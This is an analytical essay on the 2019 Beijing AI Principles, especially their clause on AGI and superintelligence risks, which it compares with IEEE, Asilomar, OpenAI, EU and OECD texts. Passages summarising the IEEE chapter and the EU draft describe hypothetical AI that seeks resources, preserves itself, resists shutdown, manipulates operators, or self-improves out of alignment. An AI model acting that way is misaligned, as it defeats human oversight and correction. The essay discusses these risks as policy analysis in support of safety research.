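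If the partners are countries, the phrase is a call for diplomacy, but if they include AI systems, the interests of those systems might matter too. Zeng was open to that idea elsewhere. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) describes his Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles as seeking mutual respect, empathy and altruism between humans and AI, and gives as examples that AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines. The Beijing AI Principles contain nothing of the kind. They refer to "*human* privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy, and rights" and extend their concern beyond people only to nature. This suggests that the Beijing text contains a trace of Zeng's larger philosophy, in a form that an endorser who did not share it could easily accept.

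Zeng kept developing the idea. A slide in his later presentation *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* is titled "From Risk Prevention to Optimizing Symbiosis". *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), which Zeng wrote with Enmeng Lu and Kang Sun, argues that a human-centred vision of AI needs refining. Reading these later views into what five organisations endorsed in 2019 would be a mistake.

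### Revising and applying the principles

The remaining two governance principles are about the rules themselves. Under "Adaptation and Moderation", people should actively consider revising AI principles, policies and regulations as the technology changes. Governance should match the state of development, so that it neither hinders proper use nor lets AI become harmful. Since this covers "AI principles", it also applies to the Beijing AI Principles, which set no date for a review and give nobody the task.

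"Subdivision and Implementation" asks for more detailed guidelines for particular fields, and for people to apply them throughout the life cycle of AI, from research to everyday use. The drafters concede with this clause that fifteen general principles cannot tell a school or a bank what to do. The blogger greentfrapp titles the clause "Detailed and practical", which is clearer than the official title.

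At least one such guideline followed. By November 2020 Zeng was presenting *Artificial Intelligence for Children*, a set of Beijing principles that puts children's interests first. It covers matters that the general list omits, including children's growth, physical and mental health, and chance to express their own wishes. Zeng connected it with the use of facial and emotion recognition in classrooms, and asked how being watched by such a system for eighteen years would affect a child. That question is far more specific than anything in "For Humanity", and a headteacher could act on it.

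### What the text leaves out

Gal praises the Beijing AI Principles for an "applied approach" with detailed and action-oriented goals, but this is too generous for most of the list. An action-oriented rule has to identify who acts, and twelve of the fourteen principles do not. The revocation mechanism and the call for field-specific guidelines give the praise some support.

The most significant gap concerns the state. None of the four governance principles gives a duty to a ministry, a court or a city government, and none separates the state's role as a regulator of AI from its role as a large user of it. The second omission bears on foreign criticism of Chinese surveillance. "Governance measures of AI should match its development status" must be addressed mainly to officials, but nobody else could show that an official had failed to comply with it.

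The Beijing AI Principles also do not define "user", "stakeholder", "huge impacts" or "monopoly". The science ministry's committee did include definitions in a similar document, its ethical norms of September 2021, which specify that "supply" covers the production, operation and sale of AI products and "use" covers buying, consuming and operating them.

The text sets no deadlines or penalties, and it provides no supervising body or complaints procedure. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of several countries and regions, found that the Chinese initiatives lacked legal enforcement, just like ethics guidelines elsewhere. But two other Chinese texts from the same weeks went further. The National Governance Principles call for accountability mechanisms that "clarify the responsibilities of researchers, developers, users, and relevant parties". Gal thought the ethical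 reviews and industry supervision in the draft Joint Pledge would make its enforcement and oversight significantly stronger, if firms adopted it.

BAAI had no power to fine anyone, so the drafters can't fairly be blamed for the lack of penalties. But they could have asked the five endorsers to report each year on what they had done, which would have needed no legal authority. China enforced rules on personal data in these years through other documents. Gal points to the Cybersecurity Law and a specification on personal information, under which the authorities suspended or banned public services that failed to comply.

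### An example: a hospital adopts an AI triage system

An imaginary case shows how much the principles settle. A city hospital buys an AI system that ranks emergency patients by urgency, based on their symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and medical history. A nurse sees the ranking and calls patients in that order. One evening a woman arrives with nausea and jaw pain. She is having a heart attack, but the system rates her as a low priority and she waits two hours.

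The *developer* has the clearest instructions. "Be Responsible" required the company to consider the risk of missed emergencies before it sold the product and to take concrete steps to prevent them. Under "Control Risks", it should have tested the system on patients like the hospital's own and kept checking it after delivery. "Be Ethical" is relevant because women having heart attacks are more likely than men to have symptoms other than chest pain, so a system that learned mostly from men's records could miss women's heart attacks more often. The company should have measured the system's errors for each sex and kept records that would let an investigator reconstruct how the system rated this woman.

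Suppose the company did measure them and found that the system missed 2 per cent of urgent cases among men and 6 per cent among women. It could bring the women's figure down to 2 per cent by rating many more women as urgent. Other patients would then wait longer, including some men with serious conditions. The phrase "as fair as possible" does not settle whether the company should accept that trade-off, or whether a system that misses 6 per cent of urgent cases in any group is fit for sale.

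If the *hospital* counts as the user, it comes under "Use Wisely and Properly". It should have trained its nurses to run the system and to understand the system's weak points, including its record with women. The principle does not specify whether a nurse may overrule the system. The requirement to make it "operate according to its design" might even mean that she should not, unless the design allows it. Most doctors would want the nurse to have the last word, and the hospital would have to write that rule itself.

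"Informed-consent" requires someone, presumably the hospital, to tell patients that software is ranking them and to get their agreement. A notice at the entrance would inform most patients, but reading it is not the same as agreeing, and an unconscious patient can do neither. Asking for consent means little unless patients who refuse can be assessed by a nurse instead, and the Beijing AI Principles do not require hospitals to offer this.

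The revocation mechanism matters after the heart attack. The hospital should be able to switch the system off and return to triage by nurses the same night, but only if it still employs enough nurses who know how to do it. If the hospital had used the system to cut its triage staff by half, it could no longer revoke the service. "Optimizing Employment" might have discouraged that cut, but losing six jobs in one hospital is probably not a "huge" impact. The same cut in every hospital in the country might be, but a health ministry would then be making the decision, and the principle does not mention health ministries.

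The *patient* mostly has entitlements. She should know about the system, consent to it and be able to learn how it affects her. Whether she also has duties depends on what "user" means. In "Use Wisely and Properly" the user is someone who operates the system, like the nurse, but in "Informed-consent" the user is someone whose rights need protection, like the patient. If she asks the hospital to remove her data, it can delete her record from its own computers, but the company may already have used the record to improve its product. The principles do not specify whether the hospital or the company has to answer her request.

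They give her no one to complain to either. Any compensation would come under ordinary law on medical injury, and the judge would not have to consider the Beijing AI Principles. The governance clauses would be more useful to later patients. "Harmony and Cooperation" supports sharing the error with other hospitals that use the system, and "Subdivision and Implementation" supports a guideline for medical AI that sets an acceptable error rate and specifies when a nurse must check the machine's ranking.

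## What does the clause on general and superintelligent AI say, and where did it come from?

The fifteenth of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, "Long-term Planning", has two sentences and 38 words. The first sentence calls for encouraging "continuous research on the potential risks of" augmented intelligence, AGI and superintelligence. The second calls for considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI "will always be beneficial to society and nature".

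The clause is mainly about research, but the drafters put it at the end of the governance principles. Their preamble treats long-term planning as a separate area, alongside research, development, use and governance, but the list of principles has no heading for it. The clause's position affects who ought to act on it. A research principle would apply to scientists, while a governance principle applies more naturally to the people who fund and direct them, such as ministers and university presidents, though the drafters name neither group.

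### The wording

"Continuous" implies that no single report can settle the subject. A committee that published an excellent study of superintelligence in 2020 and then disbanded would not have done what the clause describes. But the drafters only want someone to *encourage* the research. A ministry could do that by paying for a permanent laboratory, or a university president by giving a supportive speech once a year.

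The phrase "potential risks" doesn't specify what kind of risk the research should address, whereas "Be Responsible" requires developers to consider ethical, legal and social risks. The research could therefore cover mass unemployment, unequal access to brain implants, a machine that its makers cannot switch off, or human extinction. The word "potential" doesn't show that the drafters doubted whether AGI was possible, because they also use it for the effects of ordinary AI on jobs.

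Yi Zeng's later work helps explain why augmented intelligence appears beside AGI and superintelligence. A slide from his November 2020 talk groups all three as "super intelligent conscious living becomings" and shows two routes to them, apparently making machines more like humans and making humans more like machines. *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* more precisely describes augmented humans as people extended by technology, for example through a brain-computer interface.

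On this view, a person with a brain implant who thinks far better than everyone else raises some of the same problems as a superintelligent machine. Under the 2023 text, augmented people should not discriminate against those they surpass. Zeng's view explains the group of three better than the 2017 research on human–machine hybrids does, because it treats each as a possible rival to ordinary humans. But he offered this explanation well after the release, and an endorser in 2019 could just as easily have taken "augmented intelligence" to mean something like a radiologist using good software.

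"Strategic designs" is the hardest phrase to interpret. It could refer to the design of AI systems, such as an architecture that lets people correct a very capable machine. It could also refer to plans made by a country or an institution, such as a schedule of tests that each new system must pass before anyone builds a stronger one. The study from which the phrase probably comes supports the second meaning, since it discusses making arrangements for risks in advance.

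The designs have a demanding goal, since they should keep AI beneficial "always", a word that occurs nowhere else in the fifteen principles. Nobody can guarantee that a technology will always be beneficial, least of all one that does not exist yet. The drafters therefore combined an absolute goal with very weak verbs. The first sentence concerns research on three advanced kinds of AI, but the designs in the second cover all AI, from a translation app to a superintelligence. AI can also benefit society as a whole while harming some of its members, who would have to rely on the "For Humanity" principle, with its references to dignity and rights.

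The Chinese text probably doesn't change this reading. The blogger greentfrapp, who worked from the original, noticed some mistranslations in the English but no significant difference in meaning. But the blogger's notes give only the title of this clause, without comment, so they don't show whether "strategic designs" is a clumsy translation of a more natural Chinese phrase.

Some readers have described the clause as stronger than it is. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* paraphrases it as a call for continuously making "preventive and forecasting policy" on the risks of the three kinds of AI. A government following that version would have to produce policies, but under the actual wording it could support some research, think about a strategy and leave the law unchanged.

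### What the clause leaves out

The drafters did not predict when or whether AGI would arrive, which made the clause easier to endorse. A professor who thought AGI was two centuries away and a colleague who expected it within ten years could both agree that someone should study its risks. But the lack of a timeline makes the clause less useful for deciding how much to spend, because an institution that expects AGI in ten years should spend far more on this research than one that expects it in two hundred.

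Extinction and loss of control do not appear either. Under "Control Risks", developers should make AI systems more controllable, but the list does not mention systems that resist correction or escape from their operators. Zeng's later *Principles on Symbiosis* is more direct. It says humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence for their own benefit unless these pose "an extreme existential risk" to humanity. The five named endorsers did not have to take a position on such a statement in 2019.

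The clause also sets no limit on building AGI or superintelligence. A laboratory could build either as fast as it liked while other people studied the dangers, and both would comply with the clause. It does not make further development conditional on any result of the research, or specify what should happen if researchers conclude that the risks are unacceptable. The phrase "always be beneficial" seems to imply that development will continue and that good planning can keep it safe.

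Finally, the clause has no funder and no responsible body. This was the easiest omission for BAAI to avoid, because it had money to give. It could have reserved even two or three of its research stipends for people working on the risks of AGI.

The clause does not seem to have received much emphasis at the release. Xinhua summarised several of the principles in its report but left this one out, and it quoted Zeng only on international cooperation.

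### The study of December 2018

The clause probably came from the LAIP study, which Zeng wrote with Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu five months before the release. They collected 27 lists of AI principles: four from governments, ten from companies, and 13 from academic bodies, non-profits and other non-governmental groups. They left out technical standards and older rules for robots. From each list they took the text that expressed its main points, usually the titles of the principles, and added explanatory text where the titles were unclear.

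They then chose ten topics and a set of keywords for each. The topic "privacy", for example, had keywords such as "personal information" and "data protection". The tenth topic, "AGI/ASI", had just three: "AGI", "superintelligence" and "super intelligence". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

A search for exact keywords would miss a list that used "fair" instead of "fairness", so the group expanded the keywords with word2vec, which gives every word a vector, a long list of numbers, based on the words that tend to occur near it. Words used in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions. The group compared two words by calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors *u* and *v*, (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|), which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

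For each keyword, the program ranked other words by this measure. The researchers kept the words ranked above the first one with an obviously different meaning. They also added some phrases with similar meanings. The expanded list for "collaboration" included "collaborative" and "collaborates", and the list for "fairness" included "fair" and "unfair".

A list counted as covering a topic if any term for that topic appeared anywhere in it, and its coverage score was the number of topics covered divided by ten. A list that mentioned seven topics once each scored 70 per cent, the same as one that discussed those seven at length.

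One of the 27 lists covered all ten topics. A list's rank could depend on whether keywords or topics were counted. The software company SAP's principles ranked tenth by number of keywords, because they discuss collaboration, fairness, privacy and safety extensively. They ranked only joint fourteenth by number of topics, because they seem to omit sharing, accountability and AGI. Governments mentioned accountability significantly less often than academic and non-profit groups did, and companies wrote comparatively little about privacy and security.

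The study found that most of the lists did not cover AGI or superintelligence. It recommended "long-term strategic design" for both, so that people could see the future more clearly and prepare for potential risks.

The finding is credible as a rough description of the 27 texts, but it depends on matching keywords rather than meaning. IBM's 2017 principles, which the study quotes, include the view that AI systems "will not realistically attain consciousness or independent agency". This is a clear position on the future of AI, but it contains none of the three AGI keywords. Zeng and colleagues noticed that "self-improvement" was a danger when the Asilomar principles applied it to an advanced AI system, but a virtue when the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence applied it to researchers. They also warned that a gap in coverage may reflect a choice of emphasis and doesn't prove that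 an organisation had ignored the topic.

### How the Beijing AI Principles would score

The study came too early to include the Beijing AI Principles, but its published keywords are easy to apply to them. The table illustrates the method and is not a result from Zeng's group.

| LAIP topic | Matching words in the Beijing AI Principles | Listed keywords | Widened keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity | humanity, beneficial, well-being, dignity | Yes | Yes |
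| Collaboration | cooperation | Yes | Yes |
| Share | share, equal | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | discrimination, fair | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Security | security | Yes | Yes |
| Safety | safety, controllability | Yes | Yes |
| Accountability | accountable, responsible | No | Yes |
| AGI/ASI | AGI, superintelligence | Yes | Yes |
| **Total** | | **9 of 10** | **10 of 10** |

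The point is missing because the listed keywords for accountability are the nouns "accountability" and "responsibility", while the drafters used only the adjectives. The study doesn't include its full list of widened terms, but since it widened "fairness" to include "fair", it should also have widened "accountability" to include "accountable".

A full score would have put the Beijing AI Principles level with the best of the 27 lists, but the score depends heavily on which text is counted. Searching the fifteen titles alone for the listed keywords finds only four topics: humanity, collaboration, sharing and, through the word "informed" in "Informed-consent", privacy. The search misses AGI because the title "Long-term Planning" does not mention it. The score also depends on how finely the topics are divided. By October 2020 Zeng's group had found at least 76 lists, and when it used finer topics,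 no list covered more than 70 per cent of them.

A high score also doesn't measure commitment. A company that published only the sentence "We take no position on humanity, cooperation, inequality, fairness, transparency, privacy, security, safety, accountability or superintelligence" would score ten out of ten on the listed keywords, one more than the Beijing AI Principles, without promising anything.

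The Beijing AI Principles support research on the risks of AGI, but their long-term planning clause is a weak commitment. It calls only for encouraging and considering, and it doesn't specify who must act, by what date, or what happens if they fail.

### The Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles

The group's own Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles of 2018, which Zeng led, were the only Chinese entry among the study's 27 lists. They tied for seventh by topics covered, with eight of the ten, but ranked sixteenth by keywords because they went into little detail.

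Their view of future AI was very different from the one in the Beijing text. They described what people owe to AI, such as respect for its privacy, as well as what AI owes to people. The LAIP study drew on the same idea when it criticised existing lists as too centred on humans and said future principles should consider both humans and future AI as "cognitive living systems".

Few of the Beijing text's likely supporters shared this view. In *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, Gal (2019) compared China, Japan and South Korea by whether people there regard AI and robots as tools or as partners. According to Heath's 2020 summary of the same title, Gal placed China's government and companies towards the "tool" end, but found strong interest in partner-like machines among academics and in popular culture. Zeng was an academic who shared that interest. A text that treated AI as something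 that should "serve humanity" was more likely to win the support it needed from state institutes and an industry alliance. The Beijing AI Principles treat AI this way, and mention AGI only as a source of possible risk.

Zeng's *Principles on Symbiosis* also makes a fairly hopeful argument about superintelligence. It argues that a superintelligence that surpasses humans in every cognitive ability will probably surpass them in social intelligence too, including empathy and altruism, so humans who learn to live well with other forms of life should have some confidence in sharing a society with it. The weak point is the step from ability to motive. A skilled fraudster understands a victim's feelings very well and uses that understanding to steal. A superintelligence might likewise understand people perfectly without caring what happens to them, which is one reason the research the clause encourages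 would be worth doing.

### How strong is the link between the study and the clause?

The two texts share at least two authors, Zeng, who led both, and Enmeng Lu. Most accounts of the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles identify only Zeng, but a short biography in *Principles on Symbiosis* describes Lu as one of the main contributors. It gives no indication of which clauses Lu worked on, and there is no comparable evidence about Huangfu.

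The dates also fit. The study appeared in December 2018, and a web page by Zeng and colleagues dated 24 April 2019 introduces the LAIP website, where users could compare lists of principles by keyword, topic or paragraph. The group was therefore still working with other organisations' principles a month before BAAI released its own. TechNode (2019) mentioned the connection within three weeks of the release, but only to tell readers where to find more lists.

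The wording is the best evidence that the clause came from the study. The study's recommendation on AGI is only a few lines long, but three of its phrases reappear in the clause. "Long-term planning" is the clause's title, and "strategic designs" (singular in the study) and "potential risks" are in its text. "Potential risks" is a common phrase, so it is weak evidence, but "strategic design" is odd in English, and its use in both texts is unlikely to be a coincidence.

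It is less certain that the study's finding that most lists ignore AGI led the drafters to include the clause. Neither Zeng nor Lu has said that it did, and no published draft shows when the clause was added. Zeng was also thinking about the future of humans and AI before the count, as the Harmonious principles show. That earlier interest may have led to both the study and the clause, in which case the count gave Zeng a good argument for something he already wanted to include.

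The study's recommendation covers only AGI and superintelligence, and augmented intelligence is not among its ten topics, so the drafters must have added that term to the clause for some other reason.

One of the science ministry's research centres supported the LAIP study under a project on the social ethics of AI, so public money helped pay for a recommendation to plan for superintelligence. This funding does not show that the ministry accepted the advice, and there is no evidence that it asked for the recommendation or for the clause that followed.

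## How unusual was that clause among AI principles of the time?

At least four other texts had discussed the risks of AGI or superintelligence before May 2019, and three of them called for much more than the Beijing principles did. The clause, one of BAAI's fifteen principles, was unusual mainly because BAAI had government backing. Other government-backed bodies had either avoided the subject or failed to agree on it.

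### The engineers' chapter of 2016

The most detailed of the four came from IEEE, an international association of engineers, which published the first version of its guide *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016. An IEEE committee wrote a whole chapter on the safety of AGI and "artificial superintelligence". The committee thought that future systems might change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolutions, and that unintended behaviour would become more dangerous as systems became more capable. It cited an argument that a sufficiently capable system will by default try to acquire resources and preserve itself, because both are useful for almost any goal, so designers would have to explicitly discourage such behaviour.

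The committee also argued that engineers might find it hard to add safety later, citing the programming language C as an analogy. The designers of C marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. This saved memory, but it left programs open to buffer overflows, in which too much input spills into neighbouring memory and an attacker can take control. Decades later, these were still among the most common and damaging software flaws. The committee feared that a research team could make a similar choice early in the design of a very capable AI system and be unable to undo it.

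Its recommendations were correspondingly practical. The committee said research teams should make their systems' reasoning understandable to operators, build secure environments for testing dangerous systems, and keep systems "corrigible", meaning that they do not resist when people shut them down or modify them. Restrictions such as confining a system to an isolated computer should serve only as a backup. The committee did not consider a system safe by design if it would manipulate its operators given the means.

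Organisations aiming to build very capable systems should also set up review boards of impartial experts. The boards should decide in advance which events would trigger a special review, such as a system far exceeding expectations or rapidly improving itself. "Strategic designs" in the Beijing clause could mean measures like these, but the drafters gave no example.

The chapter's standing was weak. IEEE described the guide as a working reference tool and expressly said it was not a code of conduct or a policy statement. The recommendations were "candidate" recommendations, and the committee members might not have reached consensus on them.

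A second version followed in December 2017, according to IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. The First Edition came out in March 2019, two months before the Beijing AI Principles, without the AGI chapter. According to the acknowledgements in IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the association could not include that chapter, or those on autonomous weapons and extended reality, "for timing reasons", but all three might appear later, once IEEE had reviewed and accepted them.

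### Asilomar and the OpenAI Charter

The last five of the Asilomar principles, published by the Future of Life Institute in 2017, cover longer-term issues. They use the terms "advanced AI" and "superintelligence" rather than AGI. The nineteenth principle is to avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI capabilities. The twentieth is to plan for advanced AI with care and resources that match its importance, since it could be "a profound change in the history of life on Earth".

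The twenty-first principle comes closest to the Beijing clause, but it is more demanding. It covers the risks of AI systems, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and requires planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". Expected impact is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people has an expected toll of a million deaths, so a developer who accepts the principle cannot ignore the disaster just because it is unlikely. The Beijing clause calls for research on "potential risks" but sets no standard for how much research would be enough.

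The last two Asilomar principles would restrict what developers do. One requires strict safety and control measures for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The other permits superintelligence only if it serves widely shared ethical ideals and benefits everyone, "rather than one state or organization". The Beijing clause contains neither restriction. Asilomar's second principle also states that investments in AI should come with funding for research on its beneficial use, which gives some idea of who should pay for such research, though it does not single out AGI.

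OpenAI's 2018 Charter is narrower, because it binds only OpenAI, and stronger, because the company wrote it as a set of commitments. OpenAI committed to "doing the research required to make AGI safe" and to encouraging others to use that research. It also expected to publish less of its other research for safety and security reasons, while sharing more of its work on safety, policy and standards.

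In the Charter's best-known promise, OpenAI said it would stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and start helping it. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was much more specific than the Beijing principle against a "malicious AI race", which sets no point at which anyone should slow down. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious and how close it was to AGI, and it planned to work out the details case by case.

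The promise was firm, but OpenAI was free to rewrite it. When OpenAI issued new principles in April 2026, Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer project.

### The European draft and what became of it

The closest precedent for the Beijing clause was a short section on "potential longer-term concerns" in the *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of 18 December 2018. The European Commission had set up the 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG) to write the guidelines.

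The section gave three examples: AI systems with subjective experience, systems that make and act on their own moral judgements, and AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision. A footnote warned that each generation of a self-improving system could build a more powerful successor, which might lose its alignment with human values even if the original designers had implemented those values carefully. The group thought that all three examples seemed very distant and might be very unlikely, but that the harm could in some instances be very high. It therefore wanted society to keep them in mind and to "invest resources" in reducing uncertainty about long-term risks.

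This is nearly the same request in substance as Beijing's, made five months earlier by a body with comparable official backing. The draft is slightly firmer because it calls for investing resources, whereas research can be encouraged without committing any. It also gives a reason for the research, which the Beijing principles do not.

But the group's members had not agreed how far, if at all, these matters were a concern. In a note at the head of the section, the group called it "highly controversial" among its members and asked the public for views. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

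The group published the final guidelines on 8 April 2019 (Ó Fathaigh, 2019, *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*). Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, called the result a compromise of which he was "not proud". He complained in a newspaper article that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" (extracts in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had worked with him on passages for the guidelines near the end of the process. Häggström wrote that none of this work survived in the final version and that he shared Metzinger's disappointment (Häggström, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

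"Ignore" is a little too strong, because the final guidelines kept a brief paragraph on longer-term concerns, among the examples that follow the main requirements, and called for regular assessment of them. But the group dropped the call to invest resources and moved AGI and superintelligence into a footnote, where it recorded that many people thought them unrealistic. The guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI don't mention AGI.

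Metzinger also wrote that China had "nothing comparable" to the European guidelines and that nobody could expect genuine ethics there, given its mass surveillance. Seven weeks later, a Chinese institute gave long-term risks a more prominent place than his own group had. A clause on superintelligence does nothing for people under surveillance now, so it doesn't answer his objection. But it shows that concern about advanced AI extended beyond the West, and beyond the governments and institutions that Western critics trusted on other ethical questions.

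### The OECD and Google

The OECD's five principles, which governments adopted three days before the Beijing release, do not mention AGI or superintelligence. TechNode's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019) called the OECD text "bland" and much like every other government document on the subject, and noted in Beijing's favour that BAAI's text "even acknowledges" the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

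Google's 2018 principles, prompted by a dispute over a military contract, don't mention general AI or superintelligence either. The omission is notable because Google's corporate group included DeepMind, a laboratory trying to build AGI. In 2016, IEEE's committee had named Google DeepMind as one of the few organisations that already had a review board for such work. A company can evidently take some precautions that its published principles don't mention, so an omission from a list is weak evidence of what the organisation behind it believes or does.

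General safety principles like those of the OECD and Google apply to every AI system, including any AGI that somebody builds. However, a rule that AI must be safe throughout its life takes effect only when there is a system to test, so it gives nobody a reason to study AGI in advance. IEEE's committee argued for studying it early because some design choices may be too hard to reverse once a system exists.

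### What each text asks, and how firmly

| Text | Who should act | Request concerning very capable AI | Firmness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE, first version (2016) | Research teams and their organisations | Safety research, safe design from the start, review boards | "Candidate" recommendations without agreed status |
| Asilomar, Future of Life Institute (2017) | Mostly unnamed; developers and investors implied | Planning in proportion to risk, strict control of self-improving systems, superintelligence only for all humanity | "Must" for two principles, "should" for the others |
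| Google (2018) | Google | None | None |
| Charter, OpenAI (2018) | OpenAI | Safety research; help for a safer rival that is close to AGI | "We commit" |
| Draft, AI HLEG (December 2018) | Unnamed | Attention to long-term risks and resources to reduce uncertainty | Members disagreed |
| OECD (May 2019) | Governments and others working on AI | None | None |
| *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (May 2019) | Unnamed | Research on risks; strategic designs | "Encouraged" and "considered" |

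Suppose a laboratory in 2019 had found that its newest system could rewrite its own training program, and that each new version was more capable than the last. If the laboratory followed IEEE's advice, its review board would meet at once, because the board would have listed rapid self-improvement as a trigger. Under the Asilomar principles, the laboratory would need strict controls on the system. OpenAI, as a competitor, would offer to help if it judged that the laboratory was close to AGI and careful about safety. Under the European draft, somebody would fund research into how dangerous such systems were. Under the Beijing clause, somebody would encourage that research, and the laboratory could continue its work while the research was done.

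The Beijing text is therefore the weakest of the five that address the subject, but it has the advantage of institutional endorsement, from Peking University, Tsinghua and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Asilomar's signatures, now 5,720 by the institute's count, are from individuals. IEEE's chapter did not commit even the people who wrote it, and the European experts were divided over theirs.

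The two facts are probably connected. OpenAI needed no one else's agreement and made the most definite promise. The European group needed wording that 52 people could accept, and the passage was shortened between the draft and the final version. The Beijing clause requires so little that an endorser had hardly any reason to object. Five texts are too few to establish a rule, and nobody has described any negotiation over the Beijing clause, but the pattern fits the idea that agreement on a disputed subject requires weaker wording.

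### First, only or rare?

The clause was rare, but it was neither the first nor the only one of its kind. IEEE's committee preceded it by more than two years, and Asilomar, OpenAI and the European draft also came earlier. Most of the 27 lists in the LAIP study of December 2018 did not cover AGI or superintelligence, though that count came from the Beijing text's own lead drafter and relied on keywords.

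How unusual the clause was depends on the kind of document it is compared with. Among texts by researchers and non-profit groups, a passage on superintelligence was uncommon but well established by 2019, and the Beijing AI Principles added little to the discussion except augmented intelligence. Company principles are harder to judge from only two examples. OpenAI, then a non-profit, existed to build AGI, so its Charter could hardly have left the subject out. Google's principles, which do leave it out, are a better guide to what an ordinary technology company published.

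The Beijing text stands out most among documents from state-backed bodies. The OECD's governments left AGI out, and the Commission's experts reduced it to a footnote. BAAI gave it a separate principle in a finished text that institutions endorsed. BAAI may have been the first state-backed body to do so, but an earlier list from another publicly funded institute could still turn up, so "one of the first" is safer. The claim does not extend to governments, since no state authority had adopted BAAI's list.

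The clause also had a Chinese forerunner in Zeng's Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles, which dealt with future AI in 2018. The AIIA's draft pledge supports research on risk but does not name AGI or superintelligence, which suggests that naming them was unusual.

Danit Gal made the strongest claim that the clause was unusual. In the essay for Nesta, Gal described the principles' practical approach and "long-term outlook" as unique among the world's AI principles. Gal did not mention AGI, and described the clause only as planning for the path that AI development was expected to take. If Gal meant that no other principles looked so far ahead, the claim is wrong, because the Asilomar principles included five on longer-term issues and the Beijing principles had one.

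Gal probably knew this, since the First Edition of IEEE's guide lists Gal on the executive committee of the initiative that produced it, and the same initiative had published the AGI chapter in 2016. More charitably, Gal may have meant that combining practical goals and a long-term outlook in a single list was unique. Even that is doubtful, because IEEE's first version joined the two more thoroughly, with practical advice on the long-term risks themselves. The claim holds up best if it is limited to the kind of document Gal's essay was discussing, those from bodies with formal government endorsement. Among these, only the European experts had come close, and they had disagreed in print about whether AGI belonged in their guidelines.

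## How did foreign observers read and cite the principles?

Foreign readers in 2019 mostly treated the Beijing AI Principles as news about China's attitude to privacy and surveillance. Scholars later used the principles as evidence either that China and the West agree about AI ethics or that they differ. Few readers in either group took much interest in the fifteenth principle, on AGI and superintelligence, and some who mentioned it changed its meaning.

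### The first weeks

MIT Technology Review's article was probably the most influential early reading, since a trade fair, a law firm and at least two academic papers relied on it. The extract that EISMD reposted says the principles showed "a surprising willingness" in Chinese policy circles to discuss privacy and individual freedom, even if readers could easily dismiss such talk as insincere. It also makes a bolder suggestion, that Beijing might be rethinking how it uses AI.

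Yi Zeng and Huang Tiejun both sat on the science ministry's expert committee, so people close to policy were evidently willing to put privacy and freedom into a public document. The principles don't show that the government was rethinking its use of AI, because that would mean changing what its police and security agencies do, and BAAI had no authority over either.

*Why does Beijing suddenly care about AI ethics?* (2019), a short note from the law firm CMS, appeared on 5 June and followed the magazine's reasoning almost phrase by phrase, so it adds little as a second opinion. The word "suddenly" in its title was also wrong, because the State Council had asked in 2017 for the first ethical norms by 2020, and the 2018 white paper on AI standards had already discussed safety and ethics.

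From May 2019, foreigners could read a Chinese list of AI principles in English. TechNode pointed out that many Chinese researchers knew the English-language statements on AI ethics, while few people outside China had heard of Baidu's or Tencent's, because company representatives had mostly presented them in Chinese to domestic audiences. Some of the surprise abroad therefore arose because foreigners had not been able to follow the earlier discussion.

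Packt Hub asked whether China had another motive, to signal that it was ready to talk about ethics after the United States blacklisted the telecoms company Huawei. This is unlikely, because Zeng's group had already published its comparison of AI principles in December 2018, and the ministry's committee had existed since March. The dispute over Huawei may have made a friendly English text more welcome in May, but it can hardly explain why Zeng wrote one.

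Packt Hub also collected several comments from Twitter. Elsa Kania, an American researcher who writes about the Chinese military's use of AI, found "some laudable and some rather bizarre elements" in the text. She did not list them, but she pointed to Xi Jinping's phrase about a "community of common destiny". Tim Gordon thought the principles were a useful update on Chinese thinking and added that Europe would have to "earn the moral high ground on AI ethics". Two tweets are weak evidence of expert opinion, but they show that not all informed readers dismissed the document.

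TechNode published the fullest early assessment. It called the principles bland on the surface but said they moved the international discussion forward and had more substance than the OECD's text. It still rated Tencent's principles, which Jason Si of the company's research institute had presented in a December 2018 speech, as the most comprehensive from China. It also described the Beijing text as part of a larger shift in which China was filling gaps left by a weakening Western-built order.

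### The surveillance objection

Many critics thought the Chinese state was already using AI in ways the principles condemned. On 29 May, Sherry Wong wrote in a tweet on Packt Hub's page that automated decision-making and computer vision were violating human rights in Xinjiang, the western region where most of China's Uyghurs live. She went through the values listed in "For Humanity", noted that people there had no informed consent either, and asked whether the principles were "just for AGI".

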